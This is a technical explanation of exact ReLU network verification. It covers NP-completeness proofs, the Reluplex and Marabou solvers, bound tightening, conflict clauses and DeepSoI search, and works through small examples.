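In high dimensions, the l_∞ ball alone is a poor substitute for the l_2 ball of the same radius. With 784 pixels, the corners of the l_∞ ball are 28ε away from the clean input in l_2 distance, so a SAT verdict may well come from a point far outside the l_2 ball.

### Up to 2^n cases

With every phase fixed, a query is a linear program, so n ReLUs give up to 2^n programs to check.

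The toy query has two ReLUs, so it splits into four linear programs, one for each combination of phases. Throughout its ball, x₂ − x₁ lies between 0.02 and 0.18, so z₁ is positive and z₂ is negative. The three programs that assume other phases therefore have no solution. The fourth, with the first ReLU active and the second inactive, reduces to x₂ − x₁ ≤ 0.05, which has solutions within the ball. Four programs are easy to solve, but an ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs and so 2^300 combinations of phases, about 2 × 10^90.

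General-purpose solvers can accept ReLUs in other forms. For SMT solvers, Katz and colleagues wrote each ReLU as an if-then-else: y equals z if z ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise. For Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, they used two variables, b_on and b_off, that can only be 0 or 1 and must add up to 1. With M as a very large constant, the constraints amount to:

- y ≥ 0
- −M·b_off ≤ z − y ≤ M·b_off
- y ≤ M·b_on and z ≤ M·b_on

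If b_on is 1, the second line forces y = z, and the third has no effect because M is large. If b_off is 1, the third line forces y = 0 and z ≤ 0, and the second has no effect.

Both encodings are correct, but the solver must still search through the phases. Katz and colleagues compared solvers on eight simple queries about ACAS Xu networks, with a four-hour limit for each. Two of the four SMT solvers answered none, and the other two answered two each. Gurobi answered three in about a second each and ran out of time on the rest. According to its logs, it was fast whenever it could avoid case splits and timed out whenever it could not. Reluplex, which delays case splits as long as possible, answered all eight.

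The number of phase combinations that can actually occur is often far below the upper limit of 2^n. Soltanalian (2026) used this in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, for networks with three inputs and one hidden layer of 32 ReLUs. Each ReLU switches phase along a plane in the three-dimensional input space, and between these planes the output is linear. Its highest value over a box must therefore occur at a corner, where at least three of the 38 surfaces (the 32 planes and the box's six faces) meet. There are at most 8,436 such points, compared with 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, combinations of phases. The method depends on having few inputs, because the number of possible corners grows rapidly as inputs are added.

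### The proof of NP-completeness

Deciding queries is NP-complete, so no encoding is likely to make every query easy. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and is also NP-hard, meaning that every problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time.

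Katz and colleagues stated the result for ReLU networks with linear constraints on their inputs and outputs. The result is correct, but Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found and corrected errors in both halves of the proof.

**Hardness.** The first half translates 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into queries. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each made of three literals (variables or their negations) joined by "or", such as (a or b or not c). The problem is to decide whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes every clause true.

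The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The literal a becomes x_a, and "not a" becomes 1 − x_a. For a clause with literals l₁, l₂ and l₃, the network computes

1 − max(0, 1 − (l₁ + l₂ + l₃)).

If all three literals are false, the sum is 0 and so is the result. If at least one is true, the sum is 1 or more, the ReLU outputs 0 and the result is 1. The ReLU ensures that a clause with two or three true literals still counts only once. With m clauses, the results add up to m exactly when every clause is true, so the query requires a total of m.

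This works only if the inputs are 0 or 1. If every input is 0.5, then every literal is 0.5, every sum is 1.5 and every clause counts as true. The formula with all eight possible clauses on three variables, from (a or b or c) to (not a or not b or not c), is unsatisfiable because every assignment makes exactly one clause false, yet the input (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) gives the required total of 8. Linear constraints on the inputs can't exclude this point, because constraints that allow both 0 and 1 also allow everything in between.

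Katz and colleagues tried to exclude such points with an extra piece of network for each input x. It computes

max(0, c − x) + max(0, x − 1 + c)

for a small constant c, and the query requires the result to lie between 0 and c. (The paper writes this constant as ε, but it has nothing to do with the radius.) They intended this to hold only when x is within c of 0 or 1. But if c is 0.1 and x is 0.5, both terms are 0, which the query allows. In fact, Sälzer and Lange point out, for any c up to 1/2 the result lies in the permitted range for every x between 0 and 1. The extra piece excludes nothing.

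Their repair is to require

max(0, 1/2 − x) + max(0, x − 1/2) = 1/2.

The left side is the distance from x to 1/2, so the only solutions are x = 0 and x = 1. Katz and colleagues also fixed this half of the proof, slightly differently, in an extended version of their paper.

Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, give an expanded version of the argument, which includes a network with a single hidden layer. For a formula with n variables and m clauses, its output is

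y = Σ |x_i − 1/2| − Σ max(0, 1 − (sum of the clause's literals)),

where the first sum runs over the variables and the second over the clauses. Each absolute value takes two ReLUs, as in the repair, so the network has 2n + m in total. All inputs lie between 0 and 1. The first sum is at most n/2, and it reaches this value only if every input is 0 or 1. The second sum is never negative, and among such inputs it is zero only if every clause is true. So y can reach n/2 exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

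The same network shows that local robustness itself is hard to decide. Let the label be B if y is at least n/2, and A otherwise. At the clean input where every x_i is 1/2, y is 0, so the label is A. The l_∞ ball of radius 1/2 around this point contains exactly the inputs with every x_i between 0 and 1. The network is therefore locally robust there if and only if the formula is unsatisfiable. A fast procedure that decides local robustness for every network with one hidden layer would also solve 3-SAT.

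The other half of the proof shows that the problem is in NP, which requires a short proof for every SAT verdict. Katz and colleagues proposed using the violating input itself, which can be checked by running it through the network. Sälzer and Lange object that inputs are real numbers, and the argument doesn't limit how many digits they might need. They instead use the phase of each ReLU, which takes one bit. Fixing the phases leaves a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. This also limits the digits needed, because a standard theorem shows that a solvable linear program with rational coefficients has a solution that is not too long to write down.

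The difficulty therefore comes from the number of ReLUs. If that number has a fixed limit, so does the number of linear programs, and the problem can be solved in polynomial time however many inputs there are. Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem remains NP-hard even if all weights and biases are restricted to three values: zero, one positive number and one negative number.

Certifying a network requires an UNSAT verdict, and deciding whether a query is UNSAT is co-NP-complete because deciding whether it is SAT is NP-complete. A counterexample is a short proof of SAT, but no known method gives every UNSAT verdict a short proof, and most complexity theorists doubt that one exists. Detecting a backdoor trigger, a fixed pattern that makes the network give most inputs containing it a label chosen by an attacker, is one level harder in Wurm's classification, at least when the pattern's values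 come from a finite set.

### Worst cases and typical cases

Because the problem is NP-complete, no sound and complete solver can finish in polynomial time on every query unless P = NP. Queries about trained networks may be easier, since the networks in the proof were constructed to encode logic puzzles rather than trained on data. Katz and colleagues expected poor performance in the worst case but noted that SAT and SMT solvers often do reasonably well in practice despite similar hardness results.

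Soltanalian proved that adding a little random noise to a ReLU network's weights and biases does not always make hard queries easy. Noise could have helped if those queries depended on exact weight values, and it does help the simplex method, which is slow on some specially built problems but fast on average once they are randomly perturbed. In Soltanalian's setting, an adversary picks a network with weights and biases between −1 and 1, and each of them then receives independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2^−11, about 0.0005. No sound and complete verifier can have a polynomial expected running time for every network the adversary might pick, unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP in polynomial time with a small chance of error, which few theorists expect.

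The proof needs a network whose output still distinguishes satisfiable from unsatisfiable formulas after noise is added to its weights. A fixed difference in output might not be enough, because a large network has many noisy weights whose effects add up. Soltanalian therefore starts from a stronger known result, that it is NP-hard even to tell satisfiable formulas from those for which every assignment leaves at least a tenth of the clauses false. The network uses four ReLUs per clause, plus one that does not affect the output before noise is added. Its highest output is (m − u)/3, where u is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves false.

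For a satisfiable formula with m clauses, the highest output is m/3. For a formula of the other kind, it is at most 3m/10. A threshold halfway between these values is m/60, or about 0.017m, from each. On average, the noise shifts the output by at most about 0.009m anywhere in the box. Both the distance to the threshold and the bound on the average shift grow in proportion to m, so the distance stays larger for networks of any size. The probability that the noise changes the correct verdict is at most e^(−m/8), which is below 0.04% because the formulas in the proof have at least 64 clauses.

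Soltanalian's theorem is still about the worst case, because the adversary chooses the network before the noise is added. It rules out a guarantee that covers every network, but it does not settle whether typical trained networks are hard to verify or whether noise might help a particular solver.

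## How Reluplex reaches a verdict

Reluplex gives every variable in the query a trial value and changes these values step by step until they satisfy every constraint or Reluplex can prove that no values do. Its name combines "ReLU" and "simplex".

### The simplex method

Simplex works with equations and with ranges for single variables, so the solver first introduces a new variable for every inequality. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) uses an example with two unknowns, p and q, which must satisfy p + q ≥ 0, −2p + q ≥ 2 and −10p + q ≥ −5. In the form that simplex needs, this becomes:

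- s₁ = p + q, with s₁ ≥ 0
- s₂ = −2p + q, with s₂ ≥ 2
- s₃ = −10p + q, with s₃ ≥ −5

The three equations form the tableau. Each has one variable, called a basic variable, alone on its left side. The variables on the right, p and q, are non-basic. The solver also stores a lower bound l and an upper bound u for each variable, either of which can be infinite. An assignment α holds each variable's current value. All values start at 0, which satisfies every equation because constants such as 2 and −5 appear only in the bounds.

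From then on, the equations always hold and only the bounds can fail. The solver changes values with an update, which moves one non-basic variable and recalculates the basic variables from the equations. It cannot move a basic variable directly. When a basic variable is out of bounds, the solver first performs a pivot: it solves that variable's equation for one of the non-basic variables and substitutes the result into the other equations. In symbols, a pivot of x_i with x_j turns

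x_i = Σ c_k x_k into x_j = x_i/c_j − Σ (c_k/c_j) x_k,

where the second sum leaves out x_j. The two variables have now swapped roles, so an update can move x_i into its range.

In the example, s₂ starts at 0 but must be at least 2. The solver pivots s₂ with p, which gives p = 0.5q − 0.5s₂, and raises s₂ to 2, which moves p to −1. That makes s₁ = −1, which is too low. The solver then pivots s₁ with q and raises s₁ to 0, which moves q to 2/3 and p to −2/3. All three bounds now hold, so the solver has found a solution. The textbook compares the process to Whac-A-Mole because repairing one bound can break another.

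A pivot helps only if the chosen non-basic variable has slack, meaning room to move in the useful direction. To raise a basic variable, the solver needs a non-basic variable that has a positive coefficient and is below its upper bound, or one that has a negative coefficient and is above its lower bound. If no variable in the equation has slack, the constraints contradict one another and the verdict is UNSAT.

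Another example from the textbook has the constraints p + q ≥ 0, −p − 2q ≥ 2 and −p + q ≥ 1. With s₁, s₂ and s₃ again standing for the left sides, two pivots produce the equation

s₃ = −3s₁ − 2s₂.

Since s₁ is at least 0 and s₂ is at least 2, s₃ can be at most −4, but it has to be at least 1. The solver could raise s₃ only by lowering s₁ or s₂, and both are already at their lower bounds, so this equation alone proves that no solution exists.

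Careless choices of variables can make simplex cycle forever. Bland's rule prevents this by putting the variables in a fixed order and always taking the first one that qualifies. The solver then never repeats a set of basic variables, and since there are finitely many such sets, it must stop.

### Letting a ReLU be wrong for a while

A variable in simplex may stay outside its range for several steps before the solver corrects it. Katz and colleagues extended this approach to ReLUs. A ReLU with input z and output h requires h = max(0, z), but Reluplex treats z and h as separate variables that may temporarily violate this equation. For example, z may be 0 while h is 0.5. The solver later repairs the pair by changing one of the two values.

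This lets the solver leave a ReLU's phase open. *Proving that safety-critical neural networks do what they're supposed to* (2017), a blog post from an Intel Labs group that worked with the Reluplex team, explains that other constraints in the query often determine the phase eventually, and the solver then never has to explore both phases. An SMT solver that receives each ReLU as an "or" can't do this, because its SAT engine has to choose one side. According to the post, earlier attempts made slow progress because most of them used existing solvers as black boxes.

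Reluplex keeps the pivots and updates of simplex, along with its test for UNSAT. It adds five rules, four of them for handling ReLUs and one for recognising a solution. For a ReLU with input z and output h, they are:

| Rule | When it applies | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Update_b | z is non-basic, α(h) ≠ max(0, α(z)) and α(h) ≥ 0 | Sets z to α(h) |
| Update_f | h is non-basic and α(h) ≠ max(0, α(z)) | Sets h to max(0, α(z)) |
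| PivotForRelu | z or h is basic, and its equation contains a non-basic variable with a non-zero coefficient | Swaps the two variables |
| ReluSplit | l(z) < 0 < u(z) | Creates two cases, one with u(z) = 0 (inactive) and one with l(z) = 0 (active) |
| ReluSuccess | Every variable is within its bounds and every ReLU satisfies h = max(0, z) | Returns SAT |

The b and f stand for the backward-facing variable z and the forward-facing variable h. If z is 0 and h is 0.5, Update_b raises z to 0.5, while Update_f lowers h to 0. Update_b requires h to be at least 0 because a ReLU's output is never negative. Either repair can push other variables out of bounds, so the solver returns to the simplex rules afterwards. In the experiments by Katz and colleagues, Reluplex always brought every variable within its bounds before repairing a ReLU.

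Reluplex needs PivotForRelu because an update can only change a non-basic variable. If z and h are both basic, the solver has to swap one of them out of the basis before it can repair the pair.

A repair can also fail if h depends on z in the current tableau. Suppose the tableau contains h = z + w, with z = 1 and w = 0.5, so h = 1.5. Update_b sets z to 1.5, but h then rises to 2 and the gap is as large as before. The textbook's version avoids this by first pivoting h with w. Both z and h are then non-basic, so changing one does not change the other. According to the textbook, Katz and colleagues did not state this condition explicitly, and omitting it can waste steps.

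### A run without a case split

Katz and colleagues demonstrate the rules on the one-input network whose output is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The query asks whether an input x in [0, 1] can give an output y in [0.5, 1]. With z₁ and z₂ as the inputs of the two ReLUs and h₁ and h₂ as their outputs, the starting tableau is:

- a₁ = −x + z₁
- a₂ = x + z₂
- a₃ = −h₁ − h₂ + y

The variables a₁, a₂ and a₃ have both bounds set to 0, which forces z₁ = x, z₂ = −x and y = h₁ + h₂. The outputs h₁ and h₂ must be at least 0, and z₁ and z₂ have no bounds. The whole run takes five steps:

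| Step | x | z₁ | h₁ | z₂ | h₂ | y | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ | Still wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
| 1. Update y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | a₃ is above 0 |
| 2. Pivot a₃ with h₁, update a₃ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | h₁ ≠ max(0, z₁) |
| 3. Update_b on z₁ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | a₁ is above 0 |
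| 4. Pivot a₁ with x, update a₁ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | a₂ is above 0 |
| 5. Pivot a₂ with z₂, update a₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

After step 2, every variable is within its bounds, so simplex alone would have stopped there. But the first ReLU is still violated, because its input is 0 and its output is 0.5. Update_b raises the input to 0.5, and the last two steps adjust x and z₂. The second ReLU ends with an input of −0.5 and an output of 0, which is correct. ReluSuccess then applies, and Reluplex returns SAT with x = 0.5, after one ReLU repair and no case splits.

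The run works backwards through the network from the required output of 0.5, which determines h₁, then z₁ and finally x. Running the network forwards would mean choosing an input and checking whether the output is suitable.

Katz and colleagues say the network's output always equals its input, but their equations give |x|, which differs from x for negative inputs. The verdict in their example is still correct because the query limits inputs to [0, 1], where |x| equals x. If the query allowed inputs in [−1, 0] instead, this network could output 0.5, at x = −0.5, but an identity function could not.

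The run is also short partly because of luck. In step 4, both x and z₁ had slack, so the solver could have pivoted a₁ with z₁ instead of x. That update would have returned z₁ to 0 and undone the repair from step 3.

### When repairs go in circles

Repairs can continue forever if no solution exists. One example is the UNSAT query for the same network at the clean input 0.2 with ε = 0.25, where x lies between −0.05 and 0.45 and the output must be at least 0.5.

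The input range caps z₁ at 0.45 and z₂ at 0.05, so h₁ and h₂ have the same upper bounds. These bounds still allow an output y of 0.5, because 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5. Suppose the search reaches x = 0.45, h₁ = 0.45 and h₂ = 0.05. This assignment violates the second ReLU, because z₂ is −0.45 and h₂ should therefore be 0. If Update_f lowers h₂ to 0, y falls to 0.45. Simplex then has to bring y back to 0.5, and since h₁ is already at its maximum, it has to raise h₂ to 0.05 again. If Update_b instead raises z₂ to 0.05, x has to move to −0.05. This violates the first ReLU, and repairing it leads to the same kind of conflict.

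To avoid getting stuck, Reluplex keeps a count for each ReLU. It adds one to the count whenever it repairs that ReLU or pivots one of its variables with PivotForRelu, and it applies ReluSplit to the ReLU when the count reaches 5. Katz and colleagues chose this threshold because it worked well in their tests.

If the solver splits on the second ReLU here, each case fixes the sign of x, which also fixes the phase of the first ReLU. The output is then at most 0.45 in the inactive case and at most 0.05 in the active case, so one split is enough to reach UNSAT.

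Repairs alone can only lead to SAT. An UNSAT verdict needs a contradiction among linear constraints in every remaining case, and repairing a ReLU does not produce one. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) describes Reluplex as a branch-and-bound method, which repeatedly divides a problem and discards the parts that cannot contain a solution. In this description, case splits divide the problem, linear constraints are used to discard parts of it, and repairs are a heuristic search for a counterexample. When the answer is UNSAT, repairs mainly help to choose where to split, because the ReLUs that reach the repair limit are the ones the solver could not satisfy easily.

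### Fixing phases by tightening bounds

Delaying splits saves most work if the solver can determine phases in some other way in the meantime. Reluplex does this with bound tightening, which uses the equations in the tableau to narrow the range of each basic variable. For an equation x_i = Σ c_j x_j, the lowest possible value of x_i is

Σ c_j l(x_j) over the positive coefficients + Σ c_j u(x_j) over the negative ones.

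If the derived lower bound of x_i exceeds the current one, it becomes the new lower bound. The upper bound works the same way, with l and u exchanged. The new bounds hold for every solution of the query, whatever the current assignment is.

In the toy classifier with ε = 0.02, for example, the formula gives z₁ = x₂ − x₁ a lower bound of 0.06. The first ReLU is therefore active in every solution, and the solver never needs to split on it. A positive lower bound on h also proves that a ReLU is active, because an inactive ReLU outputs 0. A negative upper bound on z proves that the ReLU is inactive.

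When the solver fixes a ReLU's phase, the ReLU becomes a linear constraint, which can let the solver tighten more bounds and fix more phases. Each case split starts the same process by adding a new bound. Katz and colleagues often found that after Reluplex had split on about 10% of the ReLUs, bound tightening fixed the phases of all the others. For an ACAS Xu network, that is about 30 splits along one path of the search.

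Their records of how deeply the splits were nested support this. For each property that Reluplex settled, they averaged the maximum split depth over the networks tested, and the averages ranged from 21 to 69. The average was 22 for the property that rules out "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. The blog post compares the 2^22 combinations possible at that depth, about 4 million, with the 2^300 possible for the whole network. The actual search was much smaller, with 52,080 splits across 42 networks for this property, or about 1,240 per network.

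Bound tightening takes time, so ordinary simplex solvers use it sparingly. Katz and colleagues found it worthwhile for ReLUs. After every pivot, Reluplex tightened the bounds of the variable that had just become basic, and once every few thousand pivots it tightened bounds across the whole tableau.

The bounds also limit the values simplex can assign while a ReLU's phase is still open. According to the branch-and-bound paper, Reluplex then replaces h = max(0, z) with three inequalities: h ≥ z, h ≥ 0 and h ≤ u, where u is the upper bound of z. This relaxation allows every pair (z, h) that satisfies the original equation and some that don't. If even the relaxed constraints have no solution, the solver can discard the case without splitting further.

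Planet, another solver from 2017, uses a tighter relaxation that replaces the third inequality by

h ≤ u · (z − l)/(u − l),

where l is the lower bound of z. This makes a difference in the example with ε = 0.25. Reluplex's relaxation allows an output of 0.5, as the earlier bounds did. Planet's limits h₁ to 0.9(x + 0.05) and h₂ to 0.1(0.45 − x). Their sum is 0.8x + 0.09, which is at most 0.45 when x is at most 0.45. Planet's inequalities therefore prove UNSAT without any case split, while Reluplex needs one.

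Reluplex can also avoid a possible split when a bound is very close to 0, using a technique Katz and colleagues call under-approximation. If the lower bound of z is, say, −0.000001, the solver can raise it to 0 and treat the ReLU as active. This excludes the valid values of z below 0. Any solution found among the remaining values also solves the original query. If the solver finds none, it can't conclude UNSAT, because a solution may lie among the excluded values.

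### Undoing several splits at once

Tightening can push a variable's lower bound above its upper bound. No value can then satisfy both bounds, so the current combination of phases is impossible. If the solver has made no splits, the verdict is UNSAT. Otherwise, it goes back and tries another case.

When the solver reaches a contradiction, the simplest approach is to undo the latest split, but that split may have nothing to do with the contradiction. Katz and colleagues give an example with eight nested splits in which the conflicting bounds follow from the fifth, but the solver detects the conflict only after the eighth. Trying the other phase in splits 8, 7 or 6 would lead to the same contradiction, so the solver can undo all three at once and try the other phase in split 5. This is a form of conflict analysis, a standard technique in SAT and SMT solvers.

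Jumping back saves work only on the current path of the search. The same bad combination can return on another path, for example after the solver changes split 1. SAT solvers prevent this by recording a clause that forbids the combination. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents a solver that does this for neural networks, using Marabou for the arithmetic. When Marabou finds a contradiction, the solver identifies the bounds that produced it. It traces each derived bound back to the bounds it came from, until only constraints from the original query and case splits remain. Those splits cannot all hold together. If they are "ReLU 2 active" and "ReLU 5 inactive", the new clause requires ReLU 2 to be inactive or ReLU 5 to be active. A short clause like this rules out more combinations than one that lists all eight splits.

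Such clauses can also carry over from one query to the next. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) prove in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* that a clause stays valid if the next query concerns the same network and allows only inputs and outputs that the first query allowed. For example, a combination of phases that is impossible in a ball of radius 0.1 is also impossible in the ball of radius 0.05 around the same input. A combination ruled out only in the smaller ball may still be possible in the larger one, which contains more inputs.

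Reusing information from earlier queries suits searches for the largest radius at which a network is robust, because they run many queries around the same input. Elsaleh and colleagues added this technique to Marabou and measured speed-ups of up to 1.9 times on such searches and two other tasks. Katz and colleagues tested five radii around each of their ACAS Xu inputs, so this kind of reuse would apply to their queries too.

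### Soundness, completeness and termination

Soundness is easy to prove for a SAT verdict. Pivots rewrite the equations without changing which assignments satisfy them, and updates keep the equations true. Bounds only tighten during the search. ReluSuccess applies only when all bounds and all ReLUs hold, so the final assignment also satisfies the original query.

An UNSAT verdict is correct because the search never discards a solution to the query. Pivots, updates and repairs change no bounds, so they exclude no solutions. Bound tightening removes only values that the equations already rule out. At a case split, any solution has either z ≥ 0 or z ≤ 0, so it remains in at least one of the two cases.

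The remaining step is reporting a contradiction, which simplex does only when a basic variable is out of bounds and no non-basic variable in its equation has the slack to correct it. Suppose the query has a solution and a basic variable is currently below its lower bound. The solution has a higher value for that variable and satisfies the same equation, so at least one non-basic variable must differ from its current value in the direction that raises the basic variable. The solution's value for that non-basic variable is within its bounds, so the variable has slack and simplex cannot report a contradiction. If every case of the search ends in a contradiction, the query has no solution.

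Katz and colleagues prove completeness by showing that some order of applying the rules always leads to a verdict. In this order, the solver first splits on every ReLU, which creates at most 2^n cases for n ReLUs, and then solves each case by simplex with Bland's rule. Reluplex is designed to avoid this slow method, but it is enough for the proof.

The argument needs a stronger split than the one in the 2017 rules. As written, ReluSplit changes only the bounds of z, and no rule uses those bounds to tighten the bounds of h, so simplex can still give h a value other than ReLU(z). For example, a query that requires z to lie between −1 and −0.5 and h between 0.5 and 1 has no solution, because the ReLU is inactive and h must be 0. But ReluSplit does not apply, since z can't be positive, and no other rule derives a contradiction. Update_f lowers h to 0, simplex raises it back to 0.5, and the cycle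 repeats.

This gap affects completeness but not soundness, and it is easy to close. The textbook adds the equation h = z in the active case and h = 0 in the inactive case, so every case is a linear program once all phases are fixed. Katz and colleagues already describe fixing a ReLU's phase when the bounds determine it, but the formal rules omit this step.

Current solvers can avoid adding equations during the search. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes an encoding that gives each ReLU, with input z and output h, an extra variable a = h − z. Since a ReLU's output is at least as large as its input, a is never negative. The solver selects the active phase by requiring z ≥ 0 and a ≤ 0, which forces h = z. It selects the inactive phase by requiring z ≤ 0 and h ≤ 0. Both cases change only bounds, which is faster in practice than adding an equation to the tableau.

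A complete method can still run forever if the solver keeps choosing unhelpful rules. Katz and colleagues' strategy does stop, provided that each split fixes the phase completely. Bland's rule keeps each round of bound corrections finite, and the solver can repair a ReLU only a fixed number of times before splitting on it. Each path through the search splits on each ReLU at most once, so there are finitely many paths. Any fixed limit on repairs would also guarantee that the search stops, so the choice of 5 affects only speed.

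All these proofs assume exact arithmetic. The 2017 implementation used floating-point arithmetic, which rounds results, because exact fractions would have been at least ten times slower. Katz and colleagues took steps to limit rounding errors but acknowledged that this did not guarantee soundness.

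## How Marabou reaches a verdict

Marabou 2.0 follows the same broad plan as Reluplex but does more work before and between the splits. A preprocessor first simplifies the query. Marabou then tightens the bounds using the network's layer structure and searches for a counterexample with a procedure called DeepSoI. If DeepSoI finds neither a counterexample nor a contradiction, Marabou splits on a ReLU and repeats the bound tightening and the search in each case.

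A network with one input and two ReLUs is small enough to follow through these stages:

f(x) = ReLU(x + 0.5) − 2·ReLU(x).

The clean input is 0 and ε is 1, so x lies between −1 and 1. The two ReLUs have inputs z₁ = x + 0.5 and z₂ = x and outputs h₁ and h₂, and f = h₁ − 2h₂. The label changes when f is at least 0.6. As x increases, f rises from 0 at x = −0.5 to 0.5 at x = 0 and then falls. It never reaches 0.6, so the correct verdict is UNSAT.

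### Preprocessing

The preprocessor adds a variable a = h − z for each ReLU, then repeatedly propagates bounds through all the constraints, which can already fix some phases. It also merges variables that must be equal and removes those that can take only one value. It records these changes so that Marabou can report a counterexample in terms of the original variables. Wu and colleagues report in their Marabou 2.0 paper that a better data structure made the bound propagation about 60 times faster.

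Marabou also propagates bounds backwards from the violation, which is enough to settle the query in this example. The violation requires h₁ − 2h₂ ≥ 0.6. Since h₂ is never negative, h₁ is at least 0.6, so the first ReLU is active and x = h₁ − 0.5 is at least 0.1. The second ReLU is then active too, which makes h₂ at least 0.1, h₁ at least 0.8 and x at least 0.3. Two more rounds raise the lower bound of x to 0.7 and then to 1.5, which is outside the ball.

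On larger networks, many ReLUs can stay open after preprocessing. To show what happens then, the rest of the example uses only bounds derived from the input range, which put z₁ between −0.5 and 1.5 and z₂ between −1 and 1.

### Bounds from the whole network

The simplest way to bound f is to treat each node's range separately. Here h₁ is at most 1.5 and h₂ is at least 0, so f is at most 1.5. This bound is loose because h₁ reaches 1.5 only at x = 1, where h₂ is 1 rather than 0.

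By default, Marabou uses a method known as DeepPoly or CROWN, after two very similar techniques from 2019 and 2018. It keeps track of how nodes depend on earlier layers. For a ReLU whose input z ranges from l to u, with l below 0 and u above 0, it uses one line below the function and one above it:

αz ≤ h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Any α between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower line, and DeepPoly uses either 0 or 1. To bound a node, DeepPoly writes its value in terms of the previous layer, replaces each ReLU output with the appropriate line, and continues backwards until only the network's inputs remain. It then substitutes the limits of the input range.

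An upper bound on f needs the upper line for h₁, which is 0.75(x + 1), and the lower line for h₂, which is αx. This gives

f ≤ 0.75(x + 1) − 2αx.

The right side has a maximum of 1.5 (at x = 1) when α = 0, and 2 (at x = −1) when α = 1. When α = 3/8, the terms in x cancel and the bound is 0.75 for every x, which is why some other verifiers tune α. A linear program can find the same bound without tuning because it can require both h₂ ≥ 0 and h₂ ≥ x. With the upper line, these inequalities form a triangle around the ReLU's graph. Planet introduced this relaxation, which is also called the triangle relaxation.

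| Method | Upper bound on f |
| --- | --- |
| Separate ranges | 1.5 |
| DeepPoly, α = 0 | 1.5 |
| DeepPoly, α = 1 | 2 |
| Triangle relaxation | 0.75 |
| Triangle relaxation after a split on the first ReLU | 0.5 |

None of the first four bounds is below 0.6, so none certifies the input. DeepPoly gives a much tighter bound once the phases are known. If x is between 0 and 1, for example, both ReLUs are active and DeepPoly derives f = 0.5 − x, which is at most 0.5. Using separate ranges would still give an upper bound of 1.5. So Marabou runs DeepPoly again each time the search reaches a new state, and passes any new bounds to the search immediately.

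This analysis needs the network's layer structure, which Marabou tries to reconstruct from the constraints so that the user does not have to supply it. This helps with networks that standard file formats represent poorly and with queries that join several networks. Wu and colleagues describe a query that searched for endless loops in a robot's navigation. It contained one copy of the controller per time step and required the last state to equal the first. Marabou treated the chain of copies as a single large network and tightened bounds across all the steps.

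### DeepSoI: minimising the total violation

After tightening the bounds, Marabou replaces every open ReLU with its triangle relaxation and solves the resulting linear program. If the program has no solution, neither does the query. If it has one, the solution may still violate some ReLUs. In the example, the point x = 0, h₁ = 0.75, h₂ = 0 satisfies the relaxation and gives f = 0.75, but the true value of h₁ at x = 0 is 0.5.

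Reluplex would repair the ReLU, and its repairs can go round in circles. Wu, Zeljić and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities*, introduced DeepSoI to avoid this. It measures how badly an assignment violates all the ReLUs together and tries to reduce that total to zero. The error of one ReLU is

E = min(h − z, h).

The first term is zero if the ReLU behaves as active, and the second is zero if it behaves as inactive. Neither term can be negative inside the triangle, so E is zero exactly when h = max(0, z). An assignment that satisfies the relaxation is therefore a real counterexample if the sum of E over all ReLUs is zero.

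A linear program can't minimise this cost directly because of the "min". It can do so once DeepSoI has chosen one of the two terms for each ReLU, since the cost is then linear. In the example there are four choices. The table gives the lowest cost that the relaxed query allows for each, with f required to be at least 0.6:

| Term for the first ReLU | Term for the second ReLU | Lowest cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
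| h₁ − z₁ (active) | h₂ − z₂ (active) | 0.1 |
| h₁ − z₁ (active) | h₂ (inactive) | 0.1 |
| h₁ (inactive) | h₂ − z₂ (active) | 0.6 |
| h₁ (inactive) | h₂ (inactive) | 0.6 |

Both minima are 0.1 and occur at x = 0, where a violation requires h₁ to be 0.6 but it should be 0.5. No choice brings the cost to zero, so the query has no solution.

With n ReLUs there are 2^n choices, too many to try in a realistic network. DeepSoI searches them at random, with a preference for low costs. It starts with the phases suggested by the first solution, picks a ReLU at random, swaps its term and solves the new linear program. It keeps the swap if the cost has not risen, and keeps it with probability e^(−βΔ) if the cost has risen by Δ, where β is a fixed setting. Occasionally accepting a worse choice lets the search leave a region where any single swap would increase the cost.

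The 2022 experiments used β = 10, at which DeepSoI would keep a swap that raises the cost from 0.1 to 0.6 about 0.7% of the time. DeepSoI returns SAT if the cost reaches zero and gives up after a set number of rejected swaps, which was two in those experiments. Given unlimited time, the random search would find a counterexample if one existed, but there is no useful limit on how long this could take. Proving UNSAT this way would normally mean trying every choice, so Marabou splits on a ReLU instead.

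Marabou also uses the swaps to choose which ReLU to split on. For each ReLU, DeepSoI keeps a running average, called the pseudo-impact, of how much the cost changed when it swapped that ReLU's term. In the example, swapping the first ReLU's term changes the cost by 0.5 and swapping the second's leaves it unchanged, so Marabou would split on the first. These estimates are unreliable early in a run, so the 2022 version used a fixed order for the first few levels of splits.

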